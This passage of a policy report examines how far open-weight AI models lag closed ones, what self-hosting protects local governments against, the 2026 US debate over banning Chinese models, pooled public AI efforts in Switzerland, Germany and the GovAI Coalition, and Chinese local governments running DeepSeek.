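Epoch AI averages over a longer period to smooth out these swings. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test generously counts an open-weight model as caught up even if it scores slightly lower, provided the difference could be due to chance. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

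Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long it took an open model to cross each one after a closed model had. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones about 4.3 months later, in January 2025. In 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

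The most likely explanation is that developers, on purpose or by accident, train their models on public test questions or very similar ones, which can raise scores without making the models more capable. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90%, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private software test built by CAISI, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

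Some of the difference may have other causes, such as private tests often covering different skills from public ones. Testers tend to run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. On four of the eight private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark study, developers of closed models may have had access to the questions, which would exaggerate open models' lag. A county can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on its own past work, such as 50 old permit decisions that no developer has seen.

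In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to twelve months for models that fit on one consumer graphics card, and it listed no newer estimate in the fall of 2026. It warned that the lag in real work could be longer, because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Mozilla's more recent figures also suggest a considerable gap, since the best model for a single processor scored 13 points below the best for a single server.

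In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months that summer, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A short lag gives local governments better tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, but less time to fix those weaknesses before attackers can download similarly capable models and strip out the safeguards.

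How much the lag hurts a county depends on the task. A six-month-old model can probably adapt a drainage ordinance about as well as the newest one. The gap is wider for work with long documents. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. That difference could matter in a lawsuit against the national government.

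The difference in capability can also grow even as the lag in months shrinks. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He thought the lag was shorter than before, but added that more now happens in each month.

### What a downloaded model protects against

When a county runs its own copy of a model, the provider cannot change or withdraw it, as AISI notes. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point from a regulator's perspective, that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This gives more independence to a local government worried about losing service during a dispute.

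A county can get some of this protection without buying a server. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, so a customer in a dispute with one can switch to another without changing models. A cheap local model can also serve as a backup. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory, a local manager's bargaining power depends on what the manager could achieve alone. A graphics card in the county office improves what the county could do alone, even if staff use a rented model every day.

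The downloaded copy does not improve, however. If a county downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026, and never replaced it, its model would be about 27 months behind the frontier two years later. The model could still summarize reports and draft letters as well as on the first day, and staff could give it new laws to read. But the county would do worse against an opponent with newer models, and would have to download a newer one to catch up.

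Few developers can supply a model that a small government could run itself, and most of the leading ones come from China, where the companies depend on chips and on the government's goodwill. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. The committees add that newer Chinese licenses require some big companies to negotiate their own agreements with the developer, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models.

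American export rules could also slow the supply. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centers abroad to get around limits on buying advanced chips. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. If releases came a year apart and each was still 64 days behind the frontier when it came out, the lag would reach about 14 months just before the next one.

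Losing Chinese models would set self-hosting back but not end it. On Raschka's figures, the best available open-weight model would be 177 days behind instead of 93. The larger uncertainty is whether American companies would keep giving away strong models if they no longer had to compete with free Chinese ones. Publicly built models, such as one from a Swiss consortium, could be another source.

### The 2026 debate over banning Chinese models

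In the summer of 2026, the US government considered cutting off much of this supply. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a license.

Kimi K3, which matched leading American models in several areas, revived the idea in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the model's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training a model on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Senior officials then spent weeks debating sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarized in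 The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Supporters of restrictions cited national security and the alleged theft of American technology. Opponents argued that open models speed up research and help defenders find security flaws. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more broadly that rules against open weights would favor closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

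The companies had money at stake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the restrictions would lock in the two companies' position. On July 24, 77 organizations signed a letter defending open weights. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, as PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports. Both accounts could be true, because a company can favor restricting particular Chinese developers without wanting to ban open weights in general.

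The administration backed off and turned to making American open models more competitive. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release also exempted open-weight models, but *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the same day that officials were still considering whether to include them.

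By mid-October there was still no general ban, but Congress was working on narrower limits. One House bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and models substantially derived from theirs. Zhou expects such rules to discourage use beyond the agencies they cover. For example, a software company that sells to both counties and the federal government might drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions.

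Neither proposal would stop a county from running a Chinese model on its own server, but a broader law could. Nobody could switch the server off remotely, but the county's lawyers, auditors and voters would expect it to comply. The federal government could also make compliance a condition of grants. Self-hosting therefore protects a county from a supplier's decisions much better than from a national government's legal powers.

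The House committees compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Small governments could do the same with AI, since they have the most reason to choose a free model and the least ability to inspect it. But a county that owns its server can load a different model on the same machine, whereas the carriers had to buy new equipment. Most of the cost would come from testing the replacement and adapting the software around it, which the committees say can take months.

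## Governments that build or buy AI together

A single county would leave its own AI server idle most of the time, but 14 to 30 similar counties sharing one might keep it busy. Small governments that share can gain scale and still keep their own councils, unlike the Danish municipalities that had to merge.

Governments can share an AI model, the assistant software around it, or the contract terms for buying AI. Switzerland has a public model, several German states share assistants, and American cities and counties in the GovAI Coalition share contract terms.

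### Switzerland's public model

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the models on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Training the larger model used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia processors (GPUs) in CSCS's Alps supercomputer at once, and took about 6 million GPU hours in total.

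Developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameters but not the training data. The Apertus team also published its training code, intermediate versions of the model, and the scripts for assembling the data, so outsiders can check how the team made the model. The license allows anyone to change the model and use it commercially.

According to EPFL's *Apertus*, an overview of the project, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) contributed more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related research, and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes of technology, provided funding. If a GPU hour costs $2.50, the computing was worth about $25 million, or less than $3 for each of Switzerland's 9 million residents. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a canton of about 16,500 people, would have had to pay about $1,500 per resident to buy the same computing alone.

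National research institutions paid for the project, rather than the cantons pooling their own money, and three researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich lead it. Here the center created the economies of scale and gave the result away. A canton has little say in what the next version will do, but it can use, modify or keep the current one without anyone's permission.

The canton of Ticino is the clearest example of a government using Apertus. Its staff translate sensitive documents between Italian, German, French and other languages. They can use online services such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the canton's computing center installed GPUs in its own data center and set up a version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model that a local company, Artificialy, had tuned for translation.

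Tuning raised the small model's score on Artificialy's benchmark from 90% to 94%. The untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 92%, and Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 91.4%. Tuning for one task therefore helped more than using a model almost nine times as large. But Artificialy supplies the tool, so its benchmark is weaker evidence than the canton's planned trial with about 100 employees.

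Apertus does less well on broader tasks. The Zurich software agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the city's website, as a demonstration and not a city service. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) compared the larger Apertus model with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On similar questions from users, 82% of Apertus's answers were acceptable, compared with 81% for GPT-4o mini, but only 55% were good, compared with 72%. Apertus also scored 0.50 on how closely its answers followed the sources, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79.

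In a separate test with 20 identical questions, both models gave an acceptable answer every time. Twenty questions are too few to show much, since a chatbot that fails one question in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. Liip warns that its figures are practical product measures, not a scientific benchmark. Still, they suggest that a city that chose Apertus in the first months after its release would have given up quality even compared with a cheap, fairly old commercial model.

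CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to process images and audio. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Liip found the new version more useful but still behind commercial models, and that Liip had not yet used Apertus for any client. An Artificialy manager estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, replies that the team designed Apertus as a foundation for others to adapt, not as a rival to ChatGPT, and that he knows of at least 70 organizations or projects that have deployed it.

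The Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that public bodies try Apertus in pilot projects. It says that a government that insists on full digital sovereignty cannot use the best models. Ticino's experience suggests that the size of this trade-off depends on the task. For translation, the canton seems to have lost little by keeping everything in-house, but Artificialy says that Apertus still trails other open-weight models as an agent that carries out several steps by itself.

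Some of the smallest cantons have pooled knowledge instead of software. Starting in spring 2025, both Appenzell cantons, Graubünden, Thurgau, St. Gallen with its municipalities, and Liechtenstein jointly collected more than 120 possible uses of AI in government and rated the benefits, feasibility and risks of each. A press release from the government of Appenzell Innerrhoden, *Analyse zeigt Potenzial von KI in der Verwaltung* (Standeskommission Appenzell I.Rh., 2026), concludes that AI is worthwhile only if as many offices as possible use each solution. The partners plan to keep the collection up to date together. None of them has to adopt anything on the list, but sharing a list saves much less than sharing a system would.

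### The assistants of the German states

German states run most of the country's administration, including police and schools, and several have built AI assistants for their staff. Baden-Württemberg's assistant, F13, helps with writing, summarizes documents and searches administrative files. EMEA Tribune's *Baden-Württemberg to be first German state using AI in administration* credits most of the development to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg AI company. But *F13*, a post by Autarq, which builds additions to the system, credits the state's innovation lab and PD, a public-sector consulting firm. The two accounts may refer to different versions.

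The state offered a prototype of F13 to all its administrative employees in May 2023 and the full product in 2024. F13 runs in the data center of the state's own IT provider. In July 2025, the state published the code, so any government can run a copy and change it. Peter's *F13 in Saarland* reports that Saarland, a state of about a million people, is testing F13.

Baden-Württemberg pays for F13 from its own budget. A budget note quoted by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2026), the state parliament, sets aside an additional €800,000 from 2025 to expand and operate it. If 20,000 employees used F13, that would be €40 per user. A small state with 2,000 users would pay €400 per user if it spent the same amount on its own system. Saarland avoids part of that expense because the code is published, but it still has to pay for computers and support.

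Hamburg's assistant, LLMoin, has spread through its developer, Dataport, a public IT provider that several northern states own jointly. Other states, counties and towns can use LLMoin by contacting Dataport directly, according to Senatskanzlei Hamburg's *Hinweise zur Nachnutzung* (2025), a guide from the city's government. Hamburg also gives them the documents it prepared when it introduced the tool. Hamburg's employees can choose whether to use it.

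Lower Saxony soon signed a contract with Dataport but also planned to try Microsoft's assistant (Ströbele, 2025, *KI-Assistenten für Niedersachsen*). This gave it a way to compare the two and an alternative if Dataport's service or price became unattractive. In Bremen, which also uses LLMoin, the finance ministry plans and pays for the state's central AI projects, according to a Bremische Bürgerschaft document. An individual office may therefore not be free to choose its AI even if its state is.

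Governments that share the assistant can still use different models, because the software can send a question to whichever model its operator has connected. Senator für Finanzen Bremen's *LLMoin FAQ* (2025) has an entry on which models employees may use in their own administration, which suggests that the permitted models can vary between members. The choice of model matters as much for independence as the assistant's code. A state that runs open code but sends every question to a single American company can still lose its service if that company withdraws.

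Many governments have separately built similar AI assistants. ÖFIT's *Vorstudie* (2025), from a German research center on government IT, examines seven assistants used by federal, state and local administrations. It finds that they largely serve the same purposes and share many technical features, including similar open-source components. Governments have therefore paid several times for similar work. The similarities also mean that a government could probably switch assistants without retraining its staff from scratch.

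In May 2026, several states drew up a letter of intent to divide the work and avoid parallel projects. North Rhine-Westphalia's ministry for local government and digital affairs published the text (MHKBD NRW, 2026), which lists another open-source project from Baden-Württemberg, called KIVA. That state's interior ministry is developing KIVA as a standard design for AI assistants that does not depend on any one supplier. Baden-Württemberg now has at least two projects in this field, which shows how hard it is to avoid duplication even within one government.

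There is much less evidence on whether the assistants help than on how they work. ÖFIT compared the systems' purposes and design, but not the quality of letters or how long cases took. Counting the employees with access would not be enough either, because staff can ignore a voluntary tool. Better measures would be the share who still use it after several months and how often their colleagues have to correct the results. Because several states use similar tools, researchers could compare these measures across states fairly easily.

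### The GovAI Coalition's contract terms

Most small governments will buy AI rather than build it, and they usually have to accept the seller's terms. A town may not know what data a company used to train its system, or whether the company will train future versions on residents' records. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 to help public agencies address these questions together. By 2025, hundreds of local, state and other agencies had joined.

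In 2024, the coalition began publishing documents that any agency can copy and edit. Its AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor describes a system's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. A template vendor agreement adds duties to a contract, such as following rules on how the company may use the government's data. Other templates help agencies write their own AI policies. Staff from member agencies do most of the drafting, and each agency decides what to adopt. The coalition has mainly required their working hours and the time San José has spent organizing the group.

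For a small town, the form can partly replace a specialist. A clerk who doesn't know what to ask about an AI system can send the vendor a list of questions that experts from larger cities worked out. The clerk still has to judge the answers, though another member may already have reviewed the same product.

Governments that buy together can also get terms that a vendor would refuse to give just one of them. Suppose a company earns $10,000 a year from each town that uses its permit software, and letting towns delete their data on request would cost it $60,000 in engineering and legal work. If only one town insists on a deletion clause, the company would rather lose that town than agree. If ten towns refuse to sign without the clause, the company would lose $100,000 a year by holding out, so it does better to agree. It also helps if the towns use identical wording, because ten different clauses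 could force the company to do the work ten times.

The towns have this power only if they would refuse to buy without the clause, and the coalition's members don't promise to do that. If each town would rather accept the old contract than go without the software, the company can refuse the clause and keep all ten as customers. The towns would have more leverage if they bought jointly, signing one contract or none, but each would then have to accept the group's choice of product.

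There is little public evidence that vendors have changed their terms. San José publishes a register that describes the AI systems it uses, including commercial ones, which shows that at least some companies are willing to disclose information about their products, but not that they accepted new duties. A researcher could compare contracts that the same vendors signed with members and nonmembers before and after 2024. Suppose the share of contracts that ban training with city data had risen from 20% to 50% among members and from 20% to 40% among nonmembers. The difference would suggest that membership raised the share by 10 percentage points. That estimate could be too low if vendors that change their standard contracts for members offer the new version to everyone, or too high if agencies that join already bargain harder than others.

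### Whether the pool becomes a new center

The main objection to all such arrangements is that they replace towns' dependence on a national government or a company with dependence on whoever operates the shared system. The operator decides which model the assistant uses, which requests it refuses, how long it keeps records and when it is updated. The operator also writes the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. If the operator instructs the assistant to recommend a certain reading of building law, hundreds of offices may start to apply that reading without any council having voted for it.

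A seat on the operator's board gives a small member limited protection. The board has to serve all members, and one town's vote rarely decides the result. Similarly, in Seabright's model, one region's vote rarely decides a national election. The largest members also tend to pay the most and employ the experts who set the technical agenda. France's compulsory cooperatives likewise favored larger places.

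The German federal government's Center for Digital Sovereignty, ZenDiS, is a small example of how membership rules affect access. It offers an office software suite and runs the platform on which Baden-Württemberg published F13. Opposition politicians pointed out in a parliamentary question that states that had not joined ZenDiS could not buy its products directly and had to go through a cooperative that added about 2% to the price. The surcharge is minor, but these states would have more reason to worry if they depended on ZenDiS for a service they could not replace.

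Supporters of pooling reply that members can protect themselves with a right to leave, open code and a choice of suppliers. These safeguards make it cheaper to leave, which limits how much an operator can demand. Suppose a county pays €20,000 a year for a shared assistant, and the only alternative costs €25,000 a year plus €30,000 to move the data and retrain staff. Over four years, staying costs €80,000 and leaving costs €130,000. The operator could therefore raise its fee by almost €12,500 a year before the county would save money by leaving, or it could impose rules that the county dislikes as much as that increase.

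Now suppose the code is open and another company offers the same assistant for €21,000 a year, with moving costs of only €6,000. Leaving would cost €90,000 over four years, so the operator could raise its annual fee by no more than €2,500 before switching became cheaper. Being able to switch would get the county better treatment even if it never did.

The arrangements differ considerably in how well they provide this protection.

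| | Apertus | F13 | LLMoin | GovAI Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Federal research institutions; users pay to run it | Baden-Württemberg; other users pay to run their copies | Governments, through Dataport | Member agencies, mostly in staff time |
| Who decides | Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL | Baden-Württemberg, or each user for its own copy | Dataport and the governments it serves | Members draft; each agency chooses what to use |
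| What happens if a user leaves | It can keep its copy | It can keep its copy | It may lose the software | It can keep the templates |
| Open code or documents | Yes, including the training method | Yes | Reuse is through Dataport | Yes |
| Several suppliers | Yes | Possible | One | Depends on each purchase |

Apertus offers the strongest safeguards. A canton can run it on its own machines, as Ticino does, or rent it. Liip uses a copy run by the Swiss company Infomaniak, and the nonprofit service described in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) offers version 1.5. Ticino has also shown that a government can change models without giving up the tool that uses them. Artificialy's translation tool used to run on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and the canton now runs it on Apertus.

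LLMoin has weaker safeguards, since Dataport is its only supplier. Hamburg, Bremen and Lower Saxony partly own Dataport, which gives them influence that customers of a private company lack. Towns that join only as customers don't have that influence, but their contracts can protect them to some extent, for example by requiring Dataport to return their data in a format that other assistants can read.

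Open code is of little use to a government that cannot run it. *Nachhaltiges Community Management* (Mertes and Hasler, 2025), a Swiss university study of open-source projects that public administrations share, found that technical hurdles are a major barrier, especially for small administrations. A village with one clerk will not set up F13 on a new server by itself. It gains from open code only if a county or company hosts the software for it, so for the smallest governments a second supplier matters more than the code.

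A larger government can keep its own alternative to shared projects. Kanton Basel-Stadt, which consists of the city of Basel and two neighboring municipalities, has a data and AI platform run by its own IT department. The canton controls the models and the flow of data, but it also uses OpenAI and Microsoft products where they make more sense. Having both lets it join a shared project without having to rely on it. A canton the size of Appenzell Innerrhoden could hardly justify paying for such a platform.

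A right to leave can also weaken the pool for those who stay. If 30 towns share fixed costs of €300,000 a year, each pays €10,000. If ten leave, the other 20 pay €15,000 each, and some of them may then leave too. Mertes and Hasler found that shared projects need a minimum of members, commitment and funding to survive. Members can keep the right to leave and reduce this risk by agreeing on a notice period. A year's notice would give the others time to find a replacement or cut costs, and the operator would still know that it can lose a customer.

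## Chinese local governments that run DeepSeek

The right to leave a shared AI system protects a canton or a county only if a higher government cannot take that right away. Many Chinese local governments run open-weight models on government networks, and some own data centers, but higher governments can still take that right away from them. We can therefore use China to study local governments' competence separately from their independence.

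In *Techno-Federalism*, a 2025 law journal article comparing AI policy in the United States and China, Wu notes that China has no developed constitutional doctrine dividing power between central and local governments. Local authorities act on powers that the central government has delegated to them. This is delegation in Breton's sense, even when the local authority governs a city of millions.

### The first installations

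DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025. In early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected R1 to its systems for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for visiting legislators, reports that Longgang had ten local models and 40 applications. One application drafts official documents, and another passes residents' complaints to the right office.

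Other cities soon followed. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reports that Guangzhou installed DeepSeek's model on its government extranet, a private network that officials share with selected outside users. China Daily (2025) counted at least eight cities that had announced similar steps by February 17. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, in China Brief, cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March. Guiyang used it for a chatbot, a complaints hotline and emergency dispatch. Beijing's city government used it for a service that helps businesses register and fill in forms.

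Cities could adopt DeepSeek this quickly because its weights are open, so they did not have to negotiate with the company or wait for a national system. The central government had not yet announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself, but its annual work report that March called for the wide use of large AI models, so the cities were not defying it. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, they also did not depend on a foreign developer, as governments outside China do when they use DeepSeek's models.

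Local governments also used AI before DeepSeek. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed. The American research center CSET, which published a translation, notes that many of these governments focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. AI can thus make a local government better at tasks that matter to its superiors, even if residents may not value them.

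### Futian's digital employees

Futian, Shenzhen's central business district, has about 1.5 million residents, so its government is small only by Chinese standards. It released its own AI model for government use in 2023, based on Huawei's Pangu, and issued rules for AI assistants in 2024. In February 2025, after the city began supplying DeepSeek to its districts, Futian introduced 70 "AI digital employees".

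The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *深圳職務考察報告* (2025), a report on legislators' visit to Shenzhen that May, explains that the 70 employees are 70 user accounts, which offer 240 functions to more than 35 government and Communist Party departments. Departments use them to write minutes, draft law enforcement documents, explain policies and look for companies that might invest in the district. Unlike in Kingsland, each account has a "guardian", a permanent official who must approve its output before it takes effect and answers for its mistakes.

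Futian rents its servers. Officials told visitors that renting avoids a large upfront expense and lets the district change what it rents when a contract ends. Sensitive data stays on the government network. The district therefore has some control over where the model runs, but it depends on a supplier for the servers and on the city for DeepSeek.

The table lists the main gains Futian has claimed. The figures come from the Hong Kong report, the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone, and Wei's *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (2026).

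| Task | Year | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the format of official documents | 2025 | 90% less review time |
| Assigning tasks across departments | 2025 | 80% more efficient, with on-time completion up 25% |
| Sorting residents' requests by category | 2025 | Accuracy up from 70% to 95% |
| Screening companies as possible investors | 2025 | 30% more efficient |
| Checking seven documents for a hygiene license change | 2026 | Minutes instead of up to a working day |
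| Analyzing thousands of consumer complaints | 2026 | Almost instant instead of two weeks to a month |

Futian's own officials supplied the 2025 figures. The Hong Kong legislators, who spent one day in Shenzhen, repeated several without testing them. When the legislators asked about costs, officials replied that the work was still exploratory and that they could not yet say how much staff time it had taken.

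Some of the percentages are also hard to interpret. If an official spends five hours writing a document and ten minutes checking its format, a 90% cut in checking saves nine minutes, or about 3% of the total time. "80% more efficient" could refer to the time per task, the number of tasks or something else.

The later examples come from a new version built on AI agents, which Futian released on March 6, 2026. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the district commissioned a Shenzhen company to develop it, and that the company has published the core code. For a hygiene license, the agent downloads the documents, checks them and recommends a decision to the staff. Current models can read seven documents in minutes, so this step could plausibly become much faster. But applicants may not get their licenses sooner if the remaining steps are slow, and the accuracy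 of the checks depends partly on how carefully staff review them.

Futian is trying out the agents at community service centers, and officials have said they will monitor the results themselves before expanding. If they introduced the agents at some centers a few months before others, an outside researcher could compare waiting times and error rates between the two groups. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (CAICT and Peking University, December 2025) concluded that government agents in China were at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little use at scale.

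### The central rules of October 2025

Simpler government AI has spread much further. According to CAICT's *政府数智化转型发展研究报告* (2026), governments in every provincial-level region now use large models. All of these regions and 95% of prefecture-level cities, the tier between provinces and counties, have government clouds, which are shared computing systems for public agencies. The figures don't cover how many counties use AI or how much their staff rely on it.

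This growth risked wasting money. China Brief reports that many places lacked the computing power and energy to adopt AI quickly, while many of the country's new data centers were unused. Wu attributes part of this mismatch to local governments habitually building data centers for political reasons, with little regard for demand.

In October 2025, two national agencies issued common rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the National Development and Reform Commission. They assign each level of government a different role:

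- Provinces may install models and computers centrally and offer them to the governments below. They must also set up a platform that keeps one ledger of the region's government models, datasets and computing power.
- Prefecture-level governments must follow their province's requirements.
- Counties and lower governments should "in principle" use the models and computers of the government above them, and should not build or install their own.

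The agencies also warn officials against duplicating projects and chasing novelty. For general tasks such as answering questions, governments should use only models whose developers have registered them with the internet regulator. Staff must keep state secrets out of unclassified models, record where data comes from and log how the systems are used. AI is supposed to assist officials, not replace them. The rules do not prescribe a particular model, and the agencies encourage experiments with agents.

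There is a good economic argument for restricting counties. China has about 2,800 county-level governments. If each bought a server at the $350,000 assumed earlier for an American county, they would spend almost $1 billion on machines that mostly stood idle. German states are trying to avoid similar duplication by agreement, whereas a Chinese county can ask for an exception, which the words "in principle" seem to allow, but has no right to one.

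The provincial ledger also makes supervision easier, because it shows a province which AI models its counties run and on what data. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model, easier supervision strengthens the case for central control. The counties may end up with less control even if they get a better AI model than they could have installed themselves.

Futian is a city district, which has the same rank as a county. It already used the DeepSeek service that Shenzhen supplied, and its new agents are the sort of experiment the rules encourage. So it can still invent new uses for AI, but it is supposed to build them on models and computers from higher levels of government.

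### How much room local governments have to experiment

Chinese local governments have long had more freedom in practice than their legal position suggests. Wu attributes much of this to a system of targets that dates from the 1980s. Superiors judge local officials by whether they reach a target, not by how they do it. If the target is to issue permits within five days, one district can hire more clerks and another can buy AI. The national five-year plans work in a similar way. They set goals for lower governments but have traditionally left them some leeway, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

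Local AI policies differ as a result. Shenzhen's plans emphasize getting AI products to market quickly, while Beijing's city government gives more weight to public services and social stability. Courts in the two cities have also reached conflicting decisions on copyright. In 2020, a Shenzhen court ruled that the rights to an AI-written article belonged to Tencent, the local company that had developed the software. In 2023, a Beijing court ruled that the rights to an AI-generated image belonged to the person who had used the software, not to its developer. Wu found that China's highest court had not settled the question.

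The central government allows such local differences as long as they suit it. Wu, drawing on the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, writes that the central government can review, suspend, amend or spread any local experiment. China's company law, for example, grew out of reforms in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

Data centers are a more recent case. Local governments that were short of capital brought in foreign investors through joint ventures, although national rules limited foreign ownership to 50%. In April 2024, the industry ministry relaxed the limit in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, and required investors to get a license so that it could vet them. The central government thus adopted a local idea but kept control over where it applied and who could invest.

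The center eventually spread the experiment with village elections, whereas the rule against separate county models restricts an experiment. Wu writes that the center always had the authority to regulate local governments but lacked the capacity to do it.

AI could supply some of that capacity. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to adopt AI for several purposes, including assessing whether judges follow its ethics codes and guiding cases. China's cabinet, the State Council, has ordered agencies to use AI to report misconduct by officials. If these systems work well, local officials will lose some of the freedom that came from nobody being able to watch them closely.

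Wu thinks much of this centralization is still an aspiration, and that AI companies are gaining influence at both levels. Shenzhen's intermediate court has an AI system, built on a model developed by a private company, that reads case files and drafts judgments. Wu argues that courts' growing reliance on such companies for updates and security gives the companies leverage over them. A local government can therefore lose control to a supplier as well as to the center, even when it runs the system on its own network.

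### Local AI without local autonomy

Guangzhou and Longgang run DeepSeek, an open-weight model, on government networks, but they are not independent of Beijing. Running such a model is therefore not enough to make a local government independent. A downloaded model does not stop a higher government from reorganizing a county, replacing its leaders or telling it to use another model.

China's experience doesn't show that AI has made local governments less independent. They had few protected powers to lose, and Xi Jinping's efforts to centralize began in 2013, long before DeepSeek. The pattern fits the finding from American cities in the 1970s that computing strengthened whoever already dominated, but China's central government dominated both before and after AI arrived. China also doesn't show what local AI does where the law protects local powers. An American state, for example, could go to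 court to challenge an order to stop running its own model.

Even the gain in competence is uncertain. AI probably saves Futian's staff time, but most of the evidence comes from the district and its supplier. Futian is also richer and has more technical help nearby than most Chinese counties, so they may not get the same results.

### Whether better administration adds bargaining weight

Local governments can have power even without legal protection. Wu cites research on some that overinvested and fueled inflation, often in open or tacit defiance of central orders, and on some that pursued their own foreign policy initiatives. Beijing has to tolerate some of this because it relies on local governments to carry out its plans. On this view, a district that uses AI to meet its targets early becomes more valuable to the center. It can ask for exemptions, compete for the next pilot program and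 perhaps see its own rules become national policy. This would give it more influence over the center's decisions, but still no right to ignore them.

This argument is plausible for a city like Shenzhen, but AI may not add much. Local governments could defy central orders partly because Beijing could not see everything they did. Good AI systems need organized data and leave detailed logs, which make local work easier to inspect. A district's advantage may also be brief, because other governments can copy Futian's published code or hire the same company. Beijing would then no longer need Futian in particular.

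The rewards of using AI well may go to local officials instead of the places they run. Higher authorities decide whom to promote, so a district leader may use a successful AI project to win a better post elsewhere. The next leader inherits the software but might not have the same influence as the one who left.

Shenzhen's place in pilot programs is weak evidence for the argument, because the central government was testing reforms there decades before DeepSeek. A better test would compare districts of similar wealth that adopted AI at different times, and count the exemptions and pilot programs each obtained afterward. Ordinary counties have less to bargain with. If a county runs its services on its province's model, only the province can threaten to withhold the system.

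## Scale and control of the strongest models in 2026

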